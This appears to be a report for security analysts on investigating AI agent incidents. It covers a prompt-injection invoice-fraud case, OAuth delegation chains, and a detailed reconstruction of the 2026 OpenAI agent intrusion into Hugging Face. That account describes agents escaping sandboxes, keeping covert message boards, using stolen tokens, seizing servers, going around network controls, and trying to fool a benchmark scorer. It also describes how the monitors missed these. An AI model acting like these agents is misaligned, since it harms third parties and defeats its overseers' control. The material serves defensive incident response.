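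An existing monitor called AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request, scored 90.9 per cent, but it performed much better than the profile-based monitor at a fixed alert threshold. About 96 per cent of its alerts were correct, against 76 per cent for the profile-based monitor, though it caught slightly fewer of the successful attacks (91 per cent against 93). These rates imply roughly 100 false alarms for AlignmentCheck and 730 for the profile-based monitor. The monitors' scores are not on a common scale, so a better-chosen threshold would narrow the gap, but a SOC that installed the profile-based monitor with this setting would quickly notice the extra false alarms.

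Neither experiment settles how well the method would work on real company agents. The policies in the benchmark were short synthetic summaries, whereas a company's rules may be spread over dozens of documents that contradict one another. Copty and colleagues assume that the sources are authentic, but not that they are complete or that the model has represented them correctly in the profile. AgentDojo supplied only 97 runs without an attack, so the results give little evidence about false alarms on ordinary work. AgentDojo also had no cases of an agent drifting out of scope without an attacker.

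Even if a perfect profile showed that call 7 was inconsistent with the agent's approved purpose, an analyst would still have to find out what led the agent to make that call.

### Explanations to exclude before inferring a new purpose

An injected instruction is the obvious explanation to check in the Halden case, since the agent changed the account immediately after reading an outside message. The analyst should read the exact text. If it only claims that Halden has changed banks, this is ordinary invoice fraud, which might also have fooled a careless clerk. If it tells the agent to update the record and skip verification, it is prompt injection, and an outsider may have changed the agent's goal.

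The analyst can help separate these possibilities by replaying the run, keeping the false bank details and removing only the instruction. Copty and colleagues mention another technique, MELON, which hides the user's request and flags an attack if the agent still makes the same tool calls. If the accounts-payable agent changed Halden's account even with the request to process an invoice hidden, the message would be the likely cause.

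The agent may also have done what it was told, and the trace would look identical. An instruction to "keep supplier details current" could reasonably cover a new account number. The configuration snapshot would contain that wording, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote the instruction or failed to add the telephone rule.

Lost context, another cause that SC Media lists, is harder to check. Even if a configuration file contains the telephone rule, the rule may no longer have been in the model's context at call 7, so the analyst needs the text that the software sent to the model for that call. A fresh run of 14 calls is unlikely to have filled the context window, but an agent that processes a whole day's invoices in one conversation might have filled it.

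Finally, a tool may not work as described. Suppose that, according to its description, the record-editing tool submitted changes for approval, but a fault made it save them immediately. The agent would have had good reason to think a person would check the new account. The analyst would find the fault by comparing the tool's description with its behaviour in a test system.

These causes can combine, and excluding them all doesn't prove a change of purpose. Copty and colleagues cite research in which agents kept to their goals less well over long runs under pressure from their surroundings, or picked up drift from another agent's history. To support such an explanation, an analyst would want a pattern over several calls. A new goal would be more plausible if the accounts-payable agent had then looked up other suppliers' accounts or tried to conceal its edit, but the 14 calls in the trace contain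 nothing like that.

### Whether written reasoning is evidence of intent

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but sources differ on how far an analyst can rely on it to judge whether an agent's purpose or authority changed. According to Forrester, "The reasoning trace is the new stack trace." A stack trace lists the operations a program had under way when it failed, and programmers often start with it when looking for a bug. SC Media's guide takes nearly the opposite position, treating reasoning summaries as an unverified supplement and not as authoritative evidence of intent.

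The comparison with a stack trace is weak here because ordinary software produces a stack trace mechanically from its own state, whereas a model generates its reasoning as text, which can leave out whatever actually drove the decision. Forrester also wants security teams to examine goals, delegation, tool calls, data movement, changes to systems and outcomes, so the disagreement is over how much weight to give the reasoning when the other evidence is ambiguous.

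The AgentDojo experiment partly supports SC Media's position. Its monitors did well without a reasoning trace, using the user's request, the tool calls and their outputs, changes to the environment and the final answer. But they only had to detect that an attack had succeeded, which is easier than explaining why an agent departed from its purpose.

Reasoning can be a good source of leads for that. Suppose the accounts-payable agent wrote that the procedure required a telephone call, but that it had no telephone and so would update the record. This would suggest that the agent still had the rule in its context, which the analyst could confirm from the stored prompt. If the agent wrote that Halden had instructed it to make the change, the analyst could look for that instruction in the message. But reasoning that looks innocent should not clear the agent, because the absence of a motive in the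 text proves very little. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, faced this problem when they read agents' reasoning after the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Acting for a user and acting as a user

The evidence about authority is usually firmer, because other systems create much of it, but a valid credential doesn't prove that the agent was authorised to do what it did. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The agent has the technical ability to pay, and the supplier and amount may both be within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to enter a contract on the company's behalf.

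An agent may act for a user, for another system or on its own account, according to *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and its status page shows that a working group had adopted it by September 2026. The draft requires every agent to have its own identifier. When an agent acts for a user, the user has to delegate authority to it, and audit records should preserve the user's identity. The draft advises against permanent API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software, because such a key doesn't identify who is using it. If the logs show only a shared key, an analyst may have no delegation chain to trace.

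Systems usually record delegation through OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can swap one access token for another. The program sends an authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the person or system on whose behalf it is asking, and may also send an actor token, which identifies whoever will act. The server then decides whether to issue a new token and what that token allows.

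If the program sends only a subject token, the result is impersonation. The new token identifies the user alone, and the service that receives it can't distinguish the agent from the user. With an actor token, the server can record a delegation, in which both identities survive. The treasury agent's token in the Halden case might then contain this:

```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "scope": "pay-approved-invoices",
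  "act": {
    "sub": "treasury-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "accounts-payable-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top "sub" is the subject, here the finance manager. The outer "act" is the agent now acting, and the "act" nested inside it is the agent that acted before. The "may_act" field names a party eligible to act for the subject, which helps an analyst establish whether someone had approved the delegation in advance. Servers typically sign these tokens, so the tokens are better evidence of whom an agent was working for than the agent's own account.

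However, Jones and colleagues require a service to base its access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The history of earlier actors is included only for information. In the example, the payment system would therefore have to ignore the accounts-payable agent's part in the chain when deciding whether to pay.

The chain can also be incomplete or absent. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and checking the path over successive exchanges. Some of their proposed formats would deliberately disclose only part of the path, so an analyst might still have to request the rest from the issuing server. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds a similar lack of consistency between token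 types. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes using the same two fields for agents, with "act" for the agent and "sub" for the party it represents. All three documents are drafts, and a company can't assume that its suppliers' software follows any of them.

### How authority widens or survives revocation

An agent can have more authority than anyone intended even before it makes its first call. A token exchange may request several scopes (kinds of permission) for several services at once. Jones and colleagues explain that this amounts to requesting every scope at every service. If the accounts-payable agent needs to read supplier records and write payment requests, a single token with "read" and "write" for both services would also let it read payment requests and write supplier records, the extra permission it used at call 7.

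Scope can also grow after approval. OpenAI warns that a connector that could only read data when the company reviewed it may gain a write action in a later update. The agent could then do more while keeping the same name and credential. This is a good reason to follow SC Media's advice and compare an agent's authority at dispatch with its authority at the time of the incident, since a current list of permissions won't show when each one was added.

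Revoking a token doesn't necessarily revoke a new token issued in exchange for it, because the exchange doesn't closely tie the two together. Jones and colleagues let each system decide whether revoking the first also revokes the second. A server may also issue a refresh token, which lets a program obtain access even after the original credential has expired.

This could have mattered in the Halden case. Suppose the treasury agent obtained its token when it received the work after call 9, at 24 seconds, and the finance manager spotted the mistake and cancelled the accounts-payable agent's token at 28 seconds. The treasury agent could still have paid at 32.5 seconds. OpenAI treats stopping a task and revoking its authority as separate operations. Ending the task may leave a token valid in another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Short-lived tokens reduce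 the first risk, but even a one-minute token would outlast a 40-second run.

### SentinelAgent's delegation chains

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a system designed for US federal agencies, tries to make the whole delegation chain checkable. Whenever one agent delegates to another, a central service between them issues a signed token containing the two agents' identities, the permitted actions, a description of the task, the policies that apply, an expiry time and a hash of the previous token. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. An analyst can start from any action, follow the hashes back to the human who began the chain, and detect tampering along the way.

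The model has seven properties, and the service enforces six of them with fixed rules. An agent can never pass on more authority than it received, so if σᵢ is the set of actions that token *i* permits, then σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ. The policies attached at the start must remain in force at every later step. It must also be possible to reconstruct the chain and to contain damage after a violation. The service checks each call against a list of permitted operations, and each result against a list of permitted output types. The seventh property, that each subtask should preserve the original intent, depends on a keyword filter and a language model, and Patil treats it as only probabilistic.

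On a benchmark of 516 scenarios, the combined checks on intent, operations and outputs stopped all 150 attacks and blocked none of the 366 legitimate scenarios. The list of permitted operations alone caught 130 attacks and the output check caught the other 20, so the intent check did not increase the total. According to Patil, the intent check is useful because it can sometimes stop an attack before the agent receives a token.

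The intent check was also easy to evade. In a separate test, it detected only 13 per cent of malicious requests that had been carefully reworded. Some requests are ambiguous even on a careful reading. "Assess applicant records for potential program ineligibility" could describe a proper review or a plan to deny people benefits unfairly, and the difference may appear only in what the agent does next.

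Patil acknowledges that the same person designed the benchmark and the defence, and built the attacks so that one of the checks could catch them. Another 45 attacks using different tactics also failed, but these mostly tried to get around the permitted lists. The system can't stop an attacker who uses a permitted operation, produces a permitted type of output and describes the work innocently. An exhaustive software check of 2.7 million possible states found no violation of the six fixed rules. This is good evidence that the design enforces the rules, but not that they capture what an organisation wants its agents to do.

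The Halden case falls largely into that gap. If the manufacturer had put supplier edits on the permitted list, SentinelAgent would probably have allowed call 7, and the later payment would have looked normal. The rule on narrowing authority also means that the accounts-payable agent could pass the power to pay to the treasury agent only if it already had that power, yet companies often separate the two jobs so that no single party can do both. The manufacturer could instead start a second chain for the treasury agent, but would then need another way to link the two chains during an investigation. The hash-linked record would still be very useful, because it would show the analyst the authority behind each step without the need to match timestamps and account names.

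### The two tests applied to the Halden payment

SC Media recommends tracing authority backwards, from the credential of the acting agent to whoever delegated to it and on to a human. An analyst who skips this may restrict the wrong agent. Suppose the manufacturer's records show that the finance manager started the run, and that the accounts-payable agent had the overbroad token with read and write access to both services. The comparison would look like this:

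| | At dispatch, 0.0 seconds | At call 12, 32.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Accounts payable | Treasury |
| Acting for | The finance manager | The finance manager, through the accounts-payable agent |
| What its credential allowed | Read and write supplier records and payment requests | Pay approved invoices to the account on the supplier's record |
| What the company had approved | Payment of 18,400 dollars to Halden, with a telephone call before any change of bank details | The same payment, under the same rule |
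| What the agent did | Changed the account to 9951, at call 7 | Paid 18,400 dollars to 9951 |

Neither agent gained authority during the run. The accounts-payable agent could already edit supplier records at dispatch because of how someone had set up its token. At call 7, it used that access to make a change the company had not authorised. By call 12, the treasury agent was acting within its credential and paying the approved amount to the account on file. Nobody had approved account 9951, but the treasury agent had no information that would have shown this.

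The evidence about purpose is less conclusive. All 14 calls relate to paying Halden's invoice. The agent departed from the company's rules at call 7, which is enough for drift as Copty and colleagues define it, but the trace does not establish that it adopted a new goal. To determine that, the analyst would need to check the wording of the supplier's message, the agent's instructions and the results of replaying the run. The analyst can report the unauthorised change now and leave its cause open until those checks are complete.

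The authority findings are already enough to guide containment. Suspending the treasury agent would stop every supplier payment and leave the accounts-payable agent able to alter more records. Revoking the accounts-payable agent's write access to supplier records would remove the excess authority, provided the analyst also finds and cancels any tokens that still grant that access.

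## The Hugging Face intrusion as two security teams saw it

The manufacturer in the Halden example owned both agents and most of the records, so one analyst could follow the payment from start to finish. Nobody had that advantage in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had the agents' records but took nine days to learn that the agents had entered another company's systems. Hugging Face could see the intruders on its servers but did not know whose agents they were when it announced the attack.

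Most public information about OpenAI's side comes from its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released on 26 August. The company is describing its own mistakes, so the account deserves some caution, especially where it leaves out the reasons for a decision.

### Notes in a package repository

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to control what the agents can reach. An agent that writes software still needs to install packages, so OpenAI let many sandboxes use an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's program for fetching packages from outside and storing them. Many of these sandboxes logged in with the same credential.

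On 8 May, a training task asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed, but in the process it saved a file to the package repository. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. They could exchange messages this way without exploiting any flaw, because the shared credential gave them all the access they needed.

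By 26 May, agents had worked out how to make Artifactory request outside web pages for them, which gave them indirect access to the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's account records no decision in response, and agents kept using the board.

At this point, an analyst would need to ask whether agents in separate runs were working together. Analysts normally reconstruct one run at a time, but here a note from one run could cause a step in another. The shared credential would have made these links hard to trace, because the repository's log could not show which agent wrote a note and which read it.

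OpenAI's own records contained examples of agents using strangers' credentials at Hugging Face more than six weeks before the July intrusion. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file searched Hugging Face's website and used an access token that a user had left exposed. On 26 May, agents used other exposed tokens to create a repository there and to set up a small program that relayed their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity is connected to the intrusion.

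### The alert of 27 June

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. According to this chronology, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June. The model had access to Artifactory, and so to the messages earlier models had left there.

On 26 June, agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to measure a model's full ability. The agents found a flaw in Artifactory and used it to gain administrator rights with the shared credential. By 20:37 UTC they had created two administrator accounts, and before midnight they had downloaded a plug-in to the repository. Three days later they were using a plug-in to run commands on the repository.

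On 27 June, the day after the agents created those accounts, a security tool raised an alert for a port sweep, a check of which machines on a network accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as both a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. A charitable reading is that the alert looked like the harmless kind set off by testers a company has hired to break into its systems. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an analyst who traces hacking to ExploitGym may think the hacking needs no further explanation. But the exercise was supposed to take place inside the sandbox, and the agents had no permission to take over the repository or explore the network around it. Their activity was therefore outside the task envelope,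 even though it resembled the task.

The responders had established where the sweep came from, but they also needed to know what authority the agents now held. A list of Artifactory's administrators would have included two accounts that no employee had created, which would probably have changed the decision. Stopping that run might not have prevented the later intrusion, because the new model was still in training, but OpenAI would have discovered the compromise about a week sooner.

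### The outage and the restart

Instead, the agents continued until their traffic overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 5 July. This time, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories, altered settings and plug-ins that could run commands. Together, these meant that someone had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

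A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident. OpenAI stopped giving new sandboxes the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

As a response to a compromised server, this was quick and mostly sensible, and saving the storage before rebuilding was good forensic practice. But it dealt with the flaw and left the agents that had found it free to look for another. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board at the time or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Its responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had noticed it in May, but the information had not reached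 those leaders.

Before restarting, those people needed to ask why the agents had attacked the repository and whether they would do it again. Deleting the notes, as Willison reports OpenAI did, could not remove anything the new model had learned while it had access to them. OpenAI later reviewed the model's training and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for unintended tools, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. It also found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Restarting with the same kind of model and the same tasks recreated the conditions for the attack.

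The rebuilt server kept the agents off the internet for about 47 hours. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July they got through again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board, this time made from folder names. On the night of 9 July, according to OpenAI, an agent that had gained control of the machine its sandbox ran on tried to connect to the internet directly. The network controls blocked the connection, and the agent went around them through Artifactory.

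### Hugging Face's weekend

The agents used the internet to take over a poorly protected application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and it became their base outside OpenAI. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. On Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset it had designed to make a Hugging Face server reveal its settings, which included credentials. Later that day, agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

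According to OpenAI, they eventually ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first command on one server to administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion without any warning from OpenAI. The company explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it uses language models to triage its security data, and that a correlation between several signals revealed the compromise. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they had entered. Among other improvements, it then ensured that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests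 that the weekend had slowed its response. Staffing may have mattered at OpenAI too, since its alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's own logs could show what the agents had done on its servers, but much of the operation took place elsewhere. While stopping the intrusion, its team recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside application. Hugging Face used these as the basis for *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the timeline's summary, which describes the method.

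The investigators matched entries in the recovered logs to the commands the agents had run and the submissions they had made to the outside application. They compared these with Hugging Face's records from the servers, containers and API that had handled the datasets. The agents had split and encrypted many of their payloads, and the investigators deciphered most of these with the help of a language model. They reconstructed a sequence of about 17,600 actions and grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters. A person reading one cluster a minute would still need more than a hundred hours to read them all.

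Hugging Face gave much of the reading to language models, so agents were doing SOC work on evidence about other agents. Its analysis agents went through the log to build a timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They also extracted indicators of compromise, which are traces that investigators can search for on other machines. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

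The team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. A forensic log is full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. As a host of open models, it has an interest in recommending them, but a provider's refusal during an incident is a real obstacle. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

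The daily figures from the timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists, can be set beside events in OpenAI's records:

| Day in July | Actions Hugging Face recovered | Main activity in its timeline | An event in OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Escape from the sandbox and set-up of remote control | An agent posts instructions for taking over the outside application |
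| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance | An agent finds the 14 Hugging Face tokens |
| 11 | 7,677 | Spread through clusters and networks | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code | Agents download a private benchmark file of 731 megabytes |
| 13 | 1,130 | Removal of data, persistence and clean-up | Agents download private source code |

The recovered log for 11 July contains an action every 11 seconds on average. The total number of actions is a minimum, because it includes only what Hugging Face could recover. The low count for 10 July could mean that the agents did less or that some of the log was missing. It seems more likely that they did less, because OpenAI's table of key events has one entry for 10 July and twelve for 11 July.

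The two records also disagree in places. According to Dubach, Hugging Face dates the first recovered command run with full control of the outside application to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table lists agents first running code there at 08:30 and gaining full control at 11:34. OpenAI may have required stronger confirmation before listing an event, or its logs may lack the earlier command. The instructions for taking over the application appeared on the message board at 03:32, which fits Hugging Face's time better. Anyone relying on OpenAI's table alone would date the start of the application's compromise at least four hours too late.

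Hugging Face also had to correct a timing problem. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half days. Dubach says the difference affects how much data the company has to treat as exposed, how far back it must search its logs and which defences were in place at the time.

### How the two investigations met

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it described an autonomous system that seemed to be built on a security-research framework and that worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. It still did not know which model was involved. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

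That was a reasonable question for a customer, but asking whether OpenAI's own agents might be responsible would have connected the cases. OpenAI was running large numbers of agents on hacking tasks, and less than two weeks earlier it had rebuilt a server after some of them took it over. The connection is much easier to see in hindsight, since Hugging Face's description could also have fitted a criminal group. But searching OpenAI's network records for traffic to Hugging Face during those days would have been an easy way to rule out its own agents.

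The answer came through a different case, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by the identities that Artifactory used in the company's cloud systems. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and had taken full control of one of the underlying machines.

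During the clean-up on 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also examined an account where the agents had kept files, on an outside storage service that OpenAI does not name. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced.

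Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The matching credentials linked the two companies' incidents, much as a payment reference linked the complaint to one run in the Halden case. The storage account and server name made a coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part the next day.

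A network name is useful only to someone who recognises it, and it isn't clear when Hugging Face found this one. But for several days, each side held evidence that the other could have interpreted immediately, which shows why the victim of an agent intrusion should share such identifiers early with companies that might recognise them.

### What each team could see

Divided into the five planes, the evidence looked like this:

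| Plane | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agents' tasks, written reasoning and notes to one another | No direct evidence, so investigators inferred the purpose from the actions |
| Tool calls | Transcripts of the test runs | Commands in the recovered logs |
| Identity | A credential that many agents shared, and accounts that agents had created | Tokens that belonged to real users, and credentials from its own servers |
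| Data | Stolen credentials and files on the outside storage account | The datasets, secrets and code that the agents had reached |
| Infrastructure | The port sweep, the outage and the attack of 19 July | Activity on its own servers and clusters |

OpenAI's column shows what the company held, which was much more than anyone was examining at the time. Its alerts came from the infrastructure and identity planes, but the notes and reasoning that could have explained them were in the instruction plane. OpenAI says its monitoring of written reasoning had focused more on internal use of coding agents than on research runs. After Hugging Face published its timeline, Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* suggested that the main lesson was a shortage of visibility into agents' actions. That is true of Hugging Face, but OpenAI had extensive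 records of its agents, and its bigger problem was that nobody had connected them with the alerts.

Hugging Face, by contrast, could establish the damage in detail but had no access to the agents' instructions. It inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research revised that explanation after reading the transcripts.

Neither company controlled the systems in between. The agents issued many of their commands from the Modal customer's application and kept files on the unnamed storage service, so the fullest record of some steps was on other people's machines. Hugging Face obtained part of that record because it reached the agents' logs during the attack, but an investigator can't count on getting such access.

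The delegation chain also broke at the boundary between the companies. Hugging Face could trace an exposed token to the user who had received it, but that user had delegated nothing to an agent and was no more responsible than someone whose stolen password had been used. Tracing the authority back to OpenAI required evidence from outside the identity plane.

SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, describes how a threat-intelligence service found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored working material. The service catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files. The uploads covered less than nine hours of the roughly 108-hour campaign, but those were the hours when the agents rapidly gained access. This third collection of evidence could help check the other two. A damage assessment also has to cover what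 strangers could have copied, as well as what the agents read, because anything the agents left in public without encryption was open to copying.

According to the summary that Schneier reprints, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, along with operational records of some search queries. The intrusion affected more than customer content, since the agents also took source code and credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system.

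### OpenAI's changes to monitoring and response

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models, and it aims to cover every workload where a model can use tools. The monitors also examine actions and sequences of activity. The company is adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and automatic tests of whether its controls still work. A common monitoring standard across its research systems should make it easier to connect different teams' records.

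The new response rules matter more to the decision of 27 June. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects paged staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was accurate, so under this rule the responders would have had to pause the run, even if they thought it harmless.

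On the same schedule, with thirty minutes for the notification and thirty for the decision, the runs on 19 July would have stopped soon after 13:00 UTC, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. This assumes that responders could have identified the right runs quickly and that stopping them would have removed the agents from every system they had entered. OpenAI is still building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task.

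CyberScoop's coverage of OpenAI slightly overstates the new arrangement by describing it as an automatic pause for unresolved problems. A person is still expected to make the decision, and OpenAI is still working on a system to end evaluations when nobody answers a page.

OpenAI is also writing a protocol for incidents in which a model's behaviour is the problem. It will define which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. It will also specify which teams must take part and who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Those provisions address the failure of early July, when the people who knew about the message board and the people who approved the restart had different information. The protocol could work well, but it depends on responders recognising when a server alert also involves a model's behaviour.

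OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans in writing. But OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident whose details it already knew, and it gives no false alarm rate. Staff who are paged several times a night over harmless behaviour would be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly. OpenAI also tested auto-review, a feature of its coding product in which another model checks risky actions before they happen, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company examined. OpenAI already offered customers this safeguard but was not using it in these evaluations.

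### Criticism of the delay

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on one are separate faults with different remedies. The tool caught the activity of 27 June and the responders understood much of it, so a better detector would have helped little. During the intrusion of 11 to 13 July, OpenAI seems to have received no alert that its agents were inside another company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the monitoring inadequate for this reason and warns that a similar failure could be more serious if the target were a bank or hospital.

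OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". In OpenAI's defence, the agents used flaws that neither it nor JFrog had known about, and the repairs of early July closed the route that responders had found. OpenAI has less excuse for the access those flaws exposed, because sharing a credential among many sandboxes was a poor choice even before agents could find new flaws. The SANS Internet Storm Center argues that the agents used known techniques with new speed and autonomy, and it recommends the familiar remedies of narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and close monitoring of machine accounts.

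The delay may also have legal consequences. CyberScoop reports that in August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to request more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988. A prosecutor would have difficulty proving intent, because there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. An inquiry into recklessness would probably focus on what the responders knew on 27 June and what the company knew when it restarted the evaluations on 7 July.

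Forlini points out that OpenAI has not released the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't compare the agents' behaviour with their exact instructions, or check whether OpenAI told them to stay inside the sandbox.

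## How METR and Redwood Research inferred the agents' motives

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions alone that they wanted the benchmark's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who also had access to the agents' reasoning, argue in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company that thinks its agents were stealing answers will protect the answers, which would do little to stop agents that already have them and are trying to fool the scorer.

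### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied model credits worth roughly $400,000 for the analysis. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, the benchmark's role.

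The investigators had two main sources. The first was a copy of the agents' message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and once reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text a model processes), so three people could read only a tiny part of them.

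OpenAI provided the transcripts in stages, starting with about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how many were missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30 per cent.

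It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by the simpler rule that each had to mention the message board's address. Some were already in the first set. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that created them, and another six to a likely agent. Any analyst with two separately collected sets of records can run a similar test, ideally before drawing conclusions from either.

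Even the larger set included only agents that had used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them took part. Without the others for comparison, the report can't show what agents with the same impossible tasks did if they never found the board.

### From messages to a chain of assignments

The messages are hard to understand on their own. The first one on the main board reads "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it was asking for ideas because the flaw it had to exploit produced output that no other part of the program used. The investigators therefore classified the messages by both form and subject.

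Software sorted the messages by form, using opening words such as "ASK" and "HOLD". Between 7 and 13 July, it counted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas and 19,000 that asked a question or made a request. These counts describe how the agents communicated and are only weak evidence of what they wanted.

The investigators needed context to classify messages by subject, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through each transcript in sections and selected the five most important messages the agent wrote in each section and the ten most important it read. It summarised each message in light of what the agent was doing at the time. The investigators could then match the agents that wrote messages with those that read them, and another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work. The sorting was unreliable in places. Terra often confused attempts to tamper with transcripts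 with attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two categories.

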